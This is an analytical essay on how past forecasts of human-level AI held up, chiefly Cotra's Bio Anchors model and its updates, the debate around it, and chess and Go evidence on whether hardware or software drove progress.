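She also corrected her starting value for the FLOP that a dollar bought in 2020, which had been nearly ten times too low. She had assumed that this number doubles every two and a half years, so the error equaled about eight years of hardware progress.

A 2022 finding shows a weakness in starting from the brain. DeepMind researchers found that developers had been training language models on too little text, and that a smaller model trained on more text did better for the same compute. This should bring AI closer, but it pushed the date back in Cotra's model, because she had set the size of the network by comparison with the brain, and a network of that size now seemed to need more data. A reader objected that more efficient training was hardly a reason to expect AI later. The objection is sound unless AI needs a network of that size, which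 nobody has shown.

### What happened to the inputs

Alexander returned to the model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). Human-level AI had not arrived, so he could not score the predicted date. Instead he scored the model's inputs, using Epoch AI's data and the 2025 assessment by John Crox described below. Cotra had come close on spending and hardware prices, so she had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres, but she had left out the lengthening of training runs. She was far off on algorithmic progress, assuming that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year when the measured rate was about three times.

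Analysts combine these trends into "effective compute", the compute used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. Alexander reports that it grew 10.7-fold a year, the product of 3.6-fold growth in physical compute and the threefold algorithmic gain. He says that Cotra had assumed 3.6-fold growth in effective compute. That figure is doubtful because it is identical to the measured growth in physical compute, and he may have repeated it by mistake. The measured total is also uncertain, since Epoch's newer estimate of fivefold growth in physical compute would raise it to about 15-fold.

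Even allowing for these doubts, the gap in algorithmic progress is large. From 2020 to 2026, efficiency would grow about fivefold at 1.3-fold a year, and about 730-fold at threefold a year.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who retrained six image-recognition networks released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the accuracy of the 2012 winner, AlexNet. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate of one halving every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She reasoned that researchers can tune their methods directly to a narrow benchmark but couldn't do so for a transformative system that didn't exist yet. She added that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress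 than on any other main input, and that some readers would want to assume a faster rate than the paper's instead.

Those readers would have been right. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019 and researchers had already found most of the savings, while a harder task leaves more room for improvement. He cites later research in which the measured speed of improvement varied tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Hernandez and Brown had themselves found faster gains for some language and game-playing systems.

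Evidence for faster algorithmic progress was also available by 2022. Hobbhahn assumed a faster rate in his version of the model that year, and a reader of Cotra's own 2022 update asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every two and a half years, since newer data suggested one year. Yet a commenter on Alexander's post pointed out that none of her changes in 2022 simply raised this rate. The closest was her suggestion that growing investment and AI itself would speed up research.

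### How firm the threefold rate is

The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI, whose *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* attributes the yearly fall in development cost to new training techniques and better data. It gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. DeepSeek's v3 was the best open model of its kind when it appeared, and DeepSeek trained it with a tenth of the compute Meta used for the next best, Llama 3.

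Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure than the number of chips in a data centre. Crox explains in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) that the data points are few, come from different tests, and cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. The transformer design beats older designs at large scale but loses to them at small scale, so comparing small models understates the gain. Other improvements work for one family of models but are useless for the next, which makes the measured rate too high. Progress could also have been faster than threefold a year since reasoning models arrived, and Crox thought tenfold was possible. For his most cautious scenario he used 1.5-fold, to allow for critics who think Epoch's figure is too high.

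Even that cautious rate is above the 1.3-fold that Cotra assumed, so nearly all of the disagreement is about how wrong she was.

### Davidson's extension and Crox's report card

Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's model in 2023. He added a feedback loop in which AI systems take over part of the research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up further AI progress. The model therefore depends on the size of the gap between partial and full automation. Davidson estimated that going from an AI that can do 1% of tasks to one that can do all of them would take a millionfold increase in effective compute, with a hundredfold increase needed to reach 20% and a ten-thousandfold increase for the rest. Alexander says the feedback loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043, while Crox says the date for AI that could automate the whole economy is 2040 in Davidson's interactive version.

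Crox raised that version's growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to Epoch's figure of about 12-fold. He also lowered the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. To get the lower number, he guessed, partly from tests by the evaluation group METR, that the systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He estimated that those systems had used about 10^27 FLOP, and Davidson's gap implied that full automation would take about 200,000 times more effective compute.

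| Inputs to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox then worked out three scenarios with different assumptions about how soon growth slows. In the earliest, full automation arrives in 2026, which ends in less than three months. In the other two, it arrives in 2027 or 2028 and in 2035. The mean across the scenarios is 2030.

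Alexander reports that the model gives about 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch's numbers. He concludes that correcting the algorithmic rate alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close, but Crox's results don't support this. Corrected growth rates move Davidson's date by only five or six years. The rest of the change comes from a lower estimate of the computing power required, which depends on a judgment about how useful the AI systems of 2024 were. Crox calls this the more debatable change, and he based it on extrapolating from existing AI systems, not on the brain.

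Cotra's own numbers allow a rough calculation of how much the growth rate can explain. Her medium-horizon anchor is 10^11 times GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it reaches the anchor in just under eleven years, in 2031. At 3.6-fold a year it takes twenty years, until 2040. So far this agrees with Alexander. But Cotra also limited the total algorithmic gain for this anchor to a factor of a thousand, and at threefold a year AI developers would reach that limit in just over six years, around the end of 2026. If the limit held and only physical compute kept growing after that, at 3.6-fold a year, the date would be about 2034. Reaching the anchor by 2030 requires both a faster growth rate and the removal of the limit.

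The same calculation explains why the choice of anchor mattered less than critics expected. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, making the anchor a thousand times larger delays the date by only about three years. Alexander notes that using only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same result, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out. The delay from a larger anchor stays this short only while growth continues. Crox expects energy and cost to start limiting training after about 2030, and an anchor that AI has not reached by then could take much longer.

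### Disagreement over the verdict

Alexander thinks Cotra was right that progress would come from more compute and would be smooth enough to measure. In his view, one badly estimated input spoiled an otherwise good forecast. He agrees with Hobbhahn that the model was overconfident, because it treated the rates of progress in hardware and algorithms as single values. It gave dates as early as 2030 a chance of under 10%, and even Cotra's aggressive version had a median of 2040.

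A published reply to Alexander disputes that only one input was at fault. Its author accepts that a chain of rough guesses can give a good answer when each is within a factor of about two, since some will be too high and others too low. But the author argues that averaging several anchors doesn't help if the reasoning behind them is unsound, and takes the evolution anchor as a sign that it was. Nearly all the computation counted in that anchor took place in nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems have little to do with how human intelligence evolved. The author therefore sides with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had rejected the whole approach in 2021. However, the evolution anchor had little influence on the median, so its oddity is better evidence about Cotra's judgment than about the date.

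The reply makes a stronger point about reasoning models. It cites an estimate that GPT-5 took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, little more than twice GPT-4's total, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the one before. Much of GPT-5's improvement must therefore have come from something other than a larger training run, and the author credits the extra computation that reasoning models use when they answer. Cotra's model doesn't account for this computation. Alexander treats it as a small change in a quantity she wasn't measuring. Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which has risen more than twice as fast for reasoning models as for other models, suggests that he underrates it. If so, part of the corrected model's apparent success is a coincidence, because it reaches a plausible date while omitting one of the main causes of recent progress.

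### Why the more careful model gave a later date

The forecasters of the 1990s left out training compute, which made their dates too early, and algorithmic progress, which made them too late. Cotra included both. She counted all the compute needed for training, and her medium-horizon target was 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about three hundred billion times what a brain would use in a lifetime by Moravec's estimate. She assumed only about a quarter as many doublings of algorithmic efficiency as Epoch has since measured. Including training compute made her date later by much more than the slow algorithmic progress she assumed made it earlier.

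Whether Cotra's date is worse than the older ones depends on when human-level AI arrives. If it comes around 2030, her 2052 will be more than twenty years late, and the much cruder forecasts of Kurzweil and Legg will have been more accurate. If it comes in 2050, her date will be among the best. Alexander thinks a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", but the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert still gives 2050, if AGI comes this century. Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was wrong in either case.

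Cotra wrote down each assumption separately, so Crox could replace the growth rates with measured ones and see how far the date moved. This is a clear advantage over the older forecasts. Nobody can do the same for Moravec's forecast of 2040, since he never explained how he got from hardware in the 2020s to human-level robots. The separate assumptions also left much to the user's judgment. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls that when Cotra's spreadsheet came out, he changed each input to the value he thought more likely and got a median of about 2030.

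## Right for the right reasons, or lucky

The early forecasters were right that AI would advance as computers got faster, at a time when many AI researchers doubted it. But their calculations left out training compute, larger budgets and algorithmic progress, and some expected computing prices to fall much faster than they did. In a typical 1998 calculation, each of these errors alone shifts the date by 9 to 41 years. Together they shift it by only about nine, because some move it earlier and others later.

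### Yudkowsky's comparison with electric power

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that a date for human-level AI estimated from the computing power of the brain could be right only by coincidence. The essay is an invented dialogue in which he argues with Moravec in 1988, Kurzweil in the early 2000s and Open Philanthropy in 2020.

Yudkowsky's main argument is an analogy with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know that brains and computers use energy differently. He argues that they use operations just as differently, and that comparing operations sounds more sensible only because people know less about how a brain computes than about how it burns sugar.

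Moravec described AI as arriving when two lines cross. The computing power available rises steadily, while the computing power that AI needs falls as researchers learn how to build it. He could plot only the rising line. For the falling one he had a single point, the amount used by evolution's design, the brain. Engineers may need far more than that when they know little about building AI, and far less once they have learned a lot.

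ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, drew about 150,000 watts in 1945, as much as 7,500 brains, so a forecast based on watts would be wrong by at least 81 years. A forecast based on 10^14 operations per second gives 2005 for the fastest supercomputer and about 2025 for a $1,000 home computer. Operations are clearly a better measure than watts. But Yudkowsky is right that something is missing, because the brain estimate gives no reason to choose one computer over the other, and that choice moves the date by 20 years.

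In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, listed the conditions under which he would take seriously a forecast based on power use. AI would have to improve systematically as it used more power, and show insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power. Its power use would have to be approaching the brain's just as it began to succeed at vision and speech. There would also have to be no better measure than power. Computation is a better measure, because extra power is useful mainly for doing more computation.

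Computing power meets most of these conditions, but the one about insects is doubtful. Yudkowsky asked why supercomputers did not already match spiders' agility and vision, if enough hardware makes the rest easy. Ordinary computers passed Moravec's estimate for a housefly in the 1990s, and no robot of 2026 hunts as well as a spider. Robots have heavier motors and fewer sensors than spiders, so computation explains only part of the gap. The gap still counts against the method, because small animals are the only ones whose whole brains computers overtook decades ago.

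Yudkowsky also suspected in his essay that scaled-up versions of GPT-3's design would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the ability he expected of GPT-4. Models of the same general design have since gone far past GPT-4, so he underestimated how far it could go. Some of the gain came from reasoning models. Researchers did find new ways to use compute, as he expected, but within the approach he thought would stall.

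Yudkowsky also suspected that forecasters choose dates by habit. He cites a rule, which he credits to the writer Charles Platt, that forecasts always put AI thirty years away. The eight main forecasts from *Mind Children* to Legg's 2009 post put it 19 to 50 years away, with an average of 32, so the average fits the rule well but the spread does not. Habit could explain why forecasts made in the 1990s gave dates in the 2020s and 2030s. Karnofsky replied that if AI arrives when he or Yudkowsky expects, "a few decades" has been a good answer for the last few decades. His reply defends the dates, but it doesn't show that they came from anyone's calculations.

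### Whether computing power drove the progress

The case that the forecasts reflected insight rather than luck depends on whether computing power has been the main cause of progress in AI. Carl Shulman, who had questioned Legg's confidence in 2009, argued in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay that it has. Progress comes from computing power, researchers' work and time. Computing power has grown by many powers of ten since the field began, while researchers' labour has grown by only a few. Shulman cited several attempts to separate the two and concluded that hardware accounts for more of the progress. A forecaster who can model only one input in detail should therefore choose computing power.

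Shulman also thought Yudkowsky had caricatured Moravec, who expected AI to need much more computation than one brain performs in a lifetime. Moravec's numbers support this. The factory computer he imagined in 1998 would perform some 30 times as many operations in a year as a brain performs in 30 years by his estimate. Shulman conceded that AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts, but noted that the boom had begun at roughly the level of computing power Moravec expected.

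Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, objected that knowledge grows even when the number of researchers stays constant, because they keep inventing better algorithms. She asked whether a chatbot like ELIZA could compete with GPT-3 on any computer, however large. Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, answered that each algorithm has a range in which more compute improves it, and that beyond this range the gains shrink sharply. He argued that a new algorithm does little better than an old one on a small computer. Its main benefit is that it keeps improving on a large one. In Xu's account, researchers have to find the new algorithm, but most of the gain then comes from computing power.

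Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had reached a similar conclusion in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers first built human knowledge into their programs. This helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually overtook those programs. Sutton's account fits Moravec's, but Sutton picked his examples after the fact, and in each of them somebody had to invent the general method.

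*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found that computing power explains between 49% and 94% of the improvement in performance in fields that include chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. It also found that computing power has to grow exponentially to produce linear gains. This supports the forecasters' habit of counting doublings, and it weakens Shulman's argument, as another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out. If each doubling brings so little, the enormous growth in hardware doesn't by itself mean that hardware was the main cause.

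Gwern Branwen defends Moravec more narrowly. He noted that in the 1998 paper Moravec predicted only that brain-scale computing would cost $1,000 in the 2020s, and treated this as a precondition because serious research could begin only once such machines were cheap. Deep learning also took a few years to start after graphics cards became fast enough. This is a fair reading of the paper, but it makes the forecast hard to fault, because it leaves open how long after the machines AI would arrive. In 2020, Gwern also listed Moravec and Legg among the few "diehard connectionists", or believers in neural networks, who had foreseen the success of very large models. That gives Moravec too much credit, since he thought Hinton's neural networks were a dead end.

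The link between compute and ability was also much weaker when the early forecasters wrote. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalled that around 2011 a lack of good algorithms held AI back, and that he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times as large (Willison 2024). He realized this had changed when he read the GPT-3 paper in 2020, because models of that kind got better at many tasks when developers simply trained bigger ones. Yudkowsky's example from the earlier period is Netflix's million-dollar contest to predict film ratings. The winning entry of 2007 averaged 107 models, because nobody had a standard way to get better results from one large model.

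In the 1990s, Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil were extrapolating a relation between computing power and performance that held for chess and a few other tasks but not for most of AI. Moravec expected the other tasks to follow, and they did. This was an insight into the direction of AI research, but it gave no date for human-level AI.

Paul Christiano held the method to a lower standard. He argued that Yudkowsky could say it never works only by comparing it with another forecasting method, and that brain-based forecasts seemed to have done relatively well. The record of the alternatives supports him. The pioneers' predicted dates were wrong by decades, and since 2016 the surveyed researchers have moved theirs 19 years earlier.

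### Old chess programs on new computers

Chess is the one field where people have run old software on new computers and new software on old ones. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for such an experiment, after a discussion with Shulman. Chess has a long history and a consistent measure of strength, the Elo rating. A player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 75% in games between them.

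Christiano based his main comparison on measurements by Hippke, a contributor to the website LessWrong. Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computation used by Fritz, the program that won it. Modern computers would have cut the cost of winning to far less than a thousandth. So at the 1995 level of play, the gain from better hardware was at least 20 times the gain from better software.

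The answer is the opposite for the strength chess programs had reached by 2015, because no affordable amount of computation brings a 1995 program up to that level. A chess program looks further ahead on a faster computer, but each extra move of depth adds less strength than the last. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, saw signs of this in the late 1970s when he played copies of Belle against each other at different search depths. Each doubling of speed added roughly 100 rating points up to a rating of about 2,000, and beyond that the gains began to shrink.

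Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, measured how much a faster computer improves an old chess program. Rebel 6, one of the strongest programs of the early 1990s, played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on the same modern computer, drawing 18 and losing the rest. Hippke calculated that about 200 times as much computation had raised Rebel's rating by 274 points, from 2,415 to 2,689, while Stockfish 13 was rated 3,630. Hardware therefore accounted for 23% of the gap between Rebel's original rating and Stockfish's, and software for the other 77%.

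Over a shorter period, hardware and software contributed about equally. Stockfish 3, from 2013, was 379 points behind Stockfish 13 on one rating list. Home computers became about eight times faster in those eight years, which added 189 points to the old version's rating. Stockfish 3 would have needed 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13. From these results, Hippke estimated that hardware accounted for about 50% of the improvement over ten years and 22% over 25.

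| Comparison | Gain from software | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the 1995 championship, with software from 2016 | 50 times less computation | over 1,000 times less money |
| Matching Stockfish 13 with Stockfish 3, 2013–2021 | 32 times less computation | 8 times faster |
| Rating gap between Rebel 6 on a 1994 computer and Stockfish 13 | 77% of the points | 23% of the points |

The shares credited to hardware and software depend on which is changed first. A faster computer added 274 points to Rebel, but in an earlier experiment Hippke found that it added about 400 points to Stockfish 8, even though the speed gap between the old and new computers was smaller. New programs gain more from new hardware, as expected from Xu's account, so no single percentage describes the contribution of hardware or software. The gain from software also grows with the standard of play. A fifty-fold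 gain over 21 years is about 1.2-fold a year, close to the rate Cotra assumed for AI in 2020. Between 2013 and 2021, the gain was more than 1.5-fold a year.

Hippke's earlier experiment also undermines Moravec's use of Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would play at Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer with a 100 MHz chip. That chip executes at most 100 MIPS, while Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million. A better program can thus match Kasparov with 30,000 times less computation, so the 1997 match provides almost no evidence of how much computation Kasparov's brain performed.

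One reader of Christiano's request doubted that results from chess apply to AI as a whole, because "an unusually long history implies unusually slow progress". Many tasks that AI now does well were impossible for any 1995 program on any computer, so the contribution of software to those tasks has no upper limit. On this evidence, the early forecasters were right to follow computing power, but their forecasts also depended on people continuing to invent programs that could use it.

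### The four errors in years

A rough calculation shows how far the errors in the old method cancel. With a 12-month doubling time, Moravec's 1998 figures imply that a $1,000 computer would be as fast as the brain in 2016. The calculation starts from that date and assumes that the software arrives with the hardware.

Human-level AI doesn't exist yet, so the calculation uses the training run of Grok 4 in 2025. If its 5 × 10^26 FLOP took 100 days, the computers had to sustain

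5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ 8.6 × 10^6 seconds = 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s,

which is the speed of 580,000 machines at Moravec's brain estimate.

The table converts each error into years by assuming that the computing speed $1,000 buys doubles every 18 months. That was the average rate from 1998 to 2025 if graphics cards are included. The last column does the same for Kurzweil's 1999 forecast that $4,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 operations per second in 2019.

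| Error | Moravec's figures with 12-month doubling (2016) | Kurzweil, 1999 (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out training compute | 41 years too early | 29 years too early |
| Expecting prices to fall too fast | 9 years too early | 14 years too early |
| Assuming one person's budget | 29 years too late | 26 years too late |
| Leaving out algorithmic progress | 12 years too late | 12 years too late |
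| Net error | 9 years too early | 6 years too early |

The rows work as follows:

- **Training compute.** With the algorithms of 2020, Grok 4 would have needed about 243 times more computation, at Epoch AI's rate of threefold a year. That makes 1.4 × 10^8 times Moravec's brain estimate, or 27 doublings.
- **Prices.** The 12-month trend gave 2016, and a graphics card reached the speed in 2025.
- **Budgets.** xAI used the equivalent of 580,000 of the $1,000 machines, or 19 doublings.
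- **Algorithmic progress.** The factor of 243 is eight doublings.

The calculation ends with a training run in 2025, so the net error must equal the number of years between the forecast date and 2025, apart from a one-year rounding discrepancy in Kurzweil's column. The calculation is useful because it shows how large the separate errors are. With Moravec's figures, the errors that made the date too early total 50 years and those that made it too late total 41, so the second group cancels about four-fifths of the first.

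The individual rows are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that estimates of algorithmic progress could change by nearly a factor of ten if some of their assumptions changed, and that better data may account for most of what analysts call algorithmic progress. A factor of ten equals five years here, but it changes the first and fourth rows by the same amount, so the net error stays the same. The definition of success matters more. If human-level AI needs a hundred times as much training compute as Grok 4, the error from leaving training out of the forecast grows from 41 years to 51.

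Other data confirm that the budget error is large. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold in the years after 2012. Doubling every 18 months would have given a 12-fold increase. At that rate, the remaining factor of 25,000 would have taken another 22 years, but developers achieved it in less than six years, mainly by buying more chips and running them for longer.

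The errors about training and budgets partly cancel because a developer trains one system and sells many copies. A company with a million customers can therefore spend as much on training as a million people would spend on $1,000 computers. Moravec's factory computer, a thousand times as powerful as a robot's, accounts for ten of the 19 doublings in the budget row. But he did not include it when estimating his date, and neither he nor Kurzweil argued that the two omissions would offset each other.

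Prices and algorithms have no such link. Prices fell more slowly because chipmakers ran into physical limits, and algorithms improved because thousands of researchers worked on them. The similar size of the two errors, 9 years and 12 years, looks like luck.

Moravec forecast prices almost correctly because he assumed slower growth than the 12-month trend. But he expected machines to need about two more decades to cover all human skills. If human-level AI arrives soon, that delay will have been the largest mistake in his 1998 forecast.

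### Why brain estimates a thousandfold apart gave similar dates

A $1,000 computer that starts at 500 MIPS in 1998 and doubles its speed every 18 months reaches 10^13 operations per second in 2019 and 10^17 in 2039. These dates are only 20 years apart because they depend on the logarithm of the brain estimate. Every brain estimate that the early forecasters used falls between 10^13 and 10^17, so anyone who chose a number from that range at random would have got a date within ten years of 2029.

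The similar dates are therefore no evidence that the brain estimates were right. Moravec's careful work on the retina narrowed the answer by perhaps ten years, while his choice to wait for a $1,000 machine instead of a $10 million one moved it by twenty. Differences between forecasters also tended to offset each other. Kurzweil's higher brain estimate was closer to what training really takes, so his training error was 12 years smaller than the one calculated with Moravec's figures. He lost about half of that advantage by expecting prices to fall too fast.

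Yudkowsky also objected to this insensitivity to error. In his dialogue, an imaginary Moravec defends the method by noting that a thousandfold error shifts the date by only ten years. Yudkowsky answers that a wide enough range is likely to contain the truth by coincidence.

A wide range is still useful if other people's forecasts fall outside it. Karnofsky defended Cotra's model on these grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Once somebody can afford to build AI by a known, wasteful route, somebody will probably build it by that route or a cheaper one, so the model gives a rough latest date. The early brain estimates also help set an earliest date. Simon, Minsky and Good expected human-level AI by about 1980 or 1990, when AI programs ran at around 1 MIPS. Even Moravec's 1988 estimate of the brain's computing power is ten million times higher than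 that.

The estimates also gave a good reason to reject the view, common among AI researchers in the 1990s, that human-level machines were centuries away. Used this way, the method did better than the experts of both periods. It showed that human-level AI was very unlikely before the 1990s and plausible in the first half of the 21st century, but it could not pick the decade.

### Hsu's forecast for Go

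A forecast about the board game Go was right about the date but wrong about the method. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who led the design of Deep Blue, wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2007 that a machine could beat the world's best Go players within ten years. He expected it to use brute force, as Deep Blue had, and guessed that searching a trillion positions per second, about 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, would be enough.

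Most experts disagreed, because a Go player has far more possible moves than a chess player and nobody could write a good rule for judging who is ahead. As late as 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, told Wired that it might take another ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, both before Hsu's deadline of October 2017.

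AlphaGo won by combining search with neural networks, which DeepMind trained on human games and on games the program played against itself. One network suggested a few promising moves and another judged positions, so instead of relying on brute force, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions per move than Deep Blue had. It still needed a great deal of computing power to train and to play. Hsu was therefore right that faster hardware would make the difference but wrong about how a program would use it, much as Moravec was about AI as a whole.

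Hsu's success is only one case, and he may have been lucky with the timing. Christiano has argued that Go programs could improve so suddenly because few people had invested much in them before. If DeepMind had not taken up the game, a brute-force machine might not have met Hsu's deadline. Programs of his kind, without neural networks, were still losing to professionals in 2015.

### How to tell insight from luck

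The most direct evidence will come from the first human-level AI. If a copy of it runs on about 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second, the early brain estimates were informative about how much computation such abilities take. If it needs a thousand times more than that, or a thousand times less, the estimates were irrelevant, even if the forecast date is right. The trend over the following years would be better evidence than one system, because later systems will probably need less computation.

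Researchers can already test the effects of hardware and software separately. A reader of *Reasons compute may not drive AI capabilities growth* suggested reproducing the best recent AI results on a computer that people could afford ten years earlier. Ten thousand of Nvidia's leading data-centre cards from 2013, each performing about 4.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, would have taken about 15 years to repeat GPT-4's training at full speed. If better algorithms have since cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, the same cards could train an equally good model with 2026 methods in about seven months. As in chess, whether hardware or knowledge was the obstacle depends on which year's methods are used. Epoch AI suspects that many recent improvements work only at a large scale, and an actual training run on old chips would show whether the threefold rate holds on small, slow machines.

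A sound forecasting method should give about the same date whenever someone applies it, unlike a habit of saying "thirty years," which gives a later date each year. Cotra tested her model by applying it to earlier years and reported that it would have given a date of about 2050 then too. Moravec's forecasts fail this test, since his dates moved about sixty years later between the 1970s and 1998.

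The next slowdown in the growth of computing power, which John Crox expects after about 2030, may be the most informative test. If AI progress slows at the same time and by a similar amount, the forecasters were right that computing power was the main cause. If progress continues at the old rate through better algorithms alone, the agreement between the hardware trend and the arrival of capable AI was partly a coincidence. The evidence from the last slowdown, in computing power per dollar, is mixed, because AI progress sped up a few years later but partly through larger budgets.
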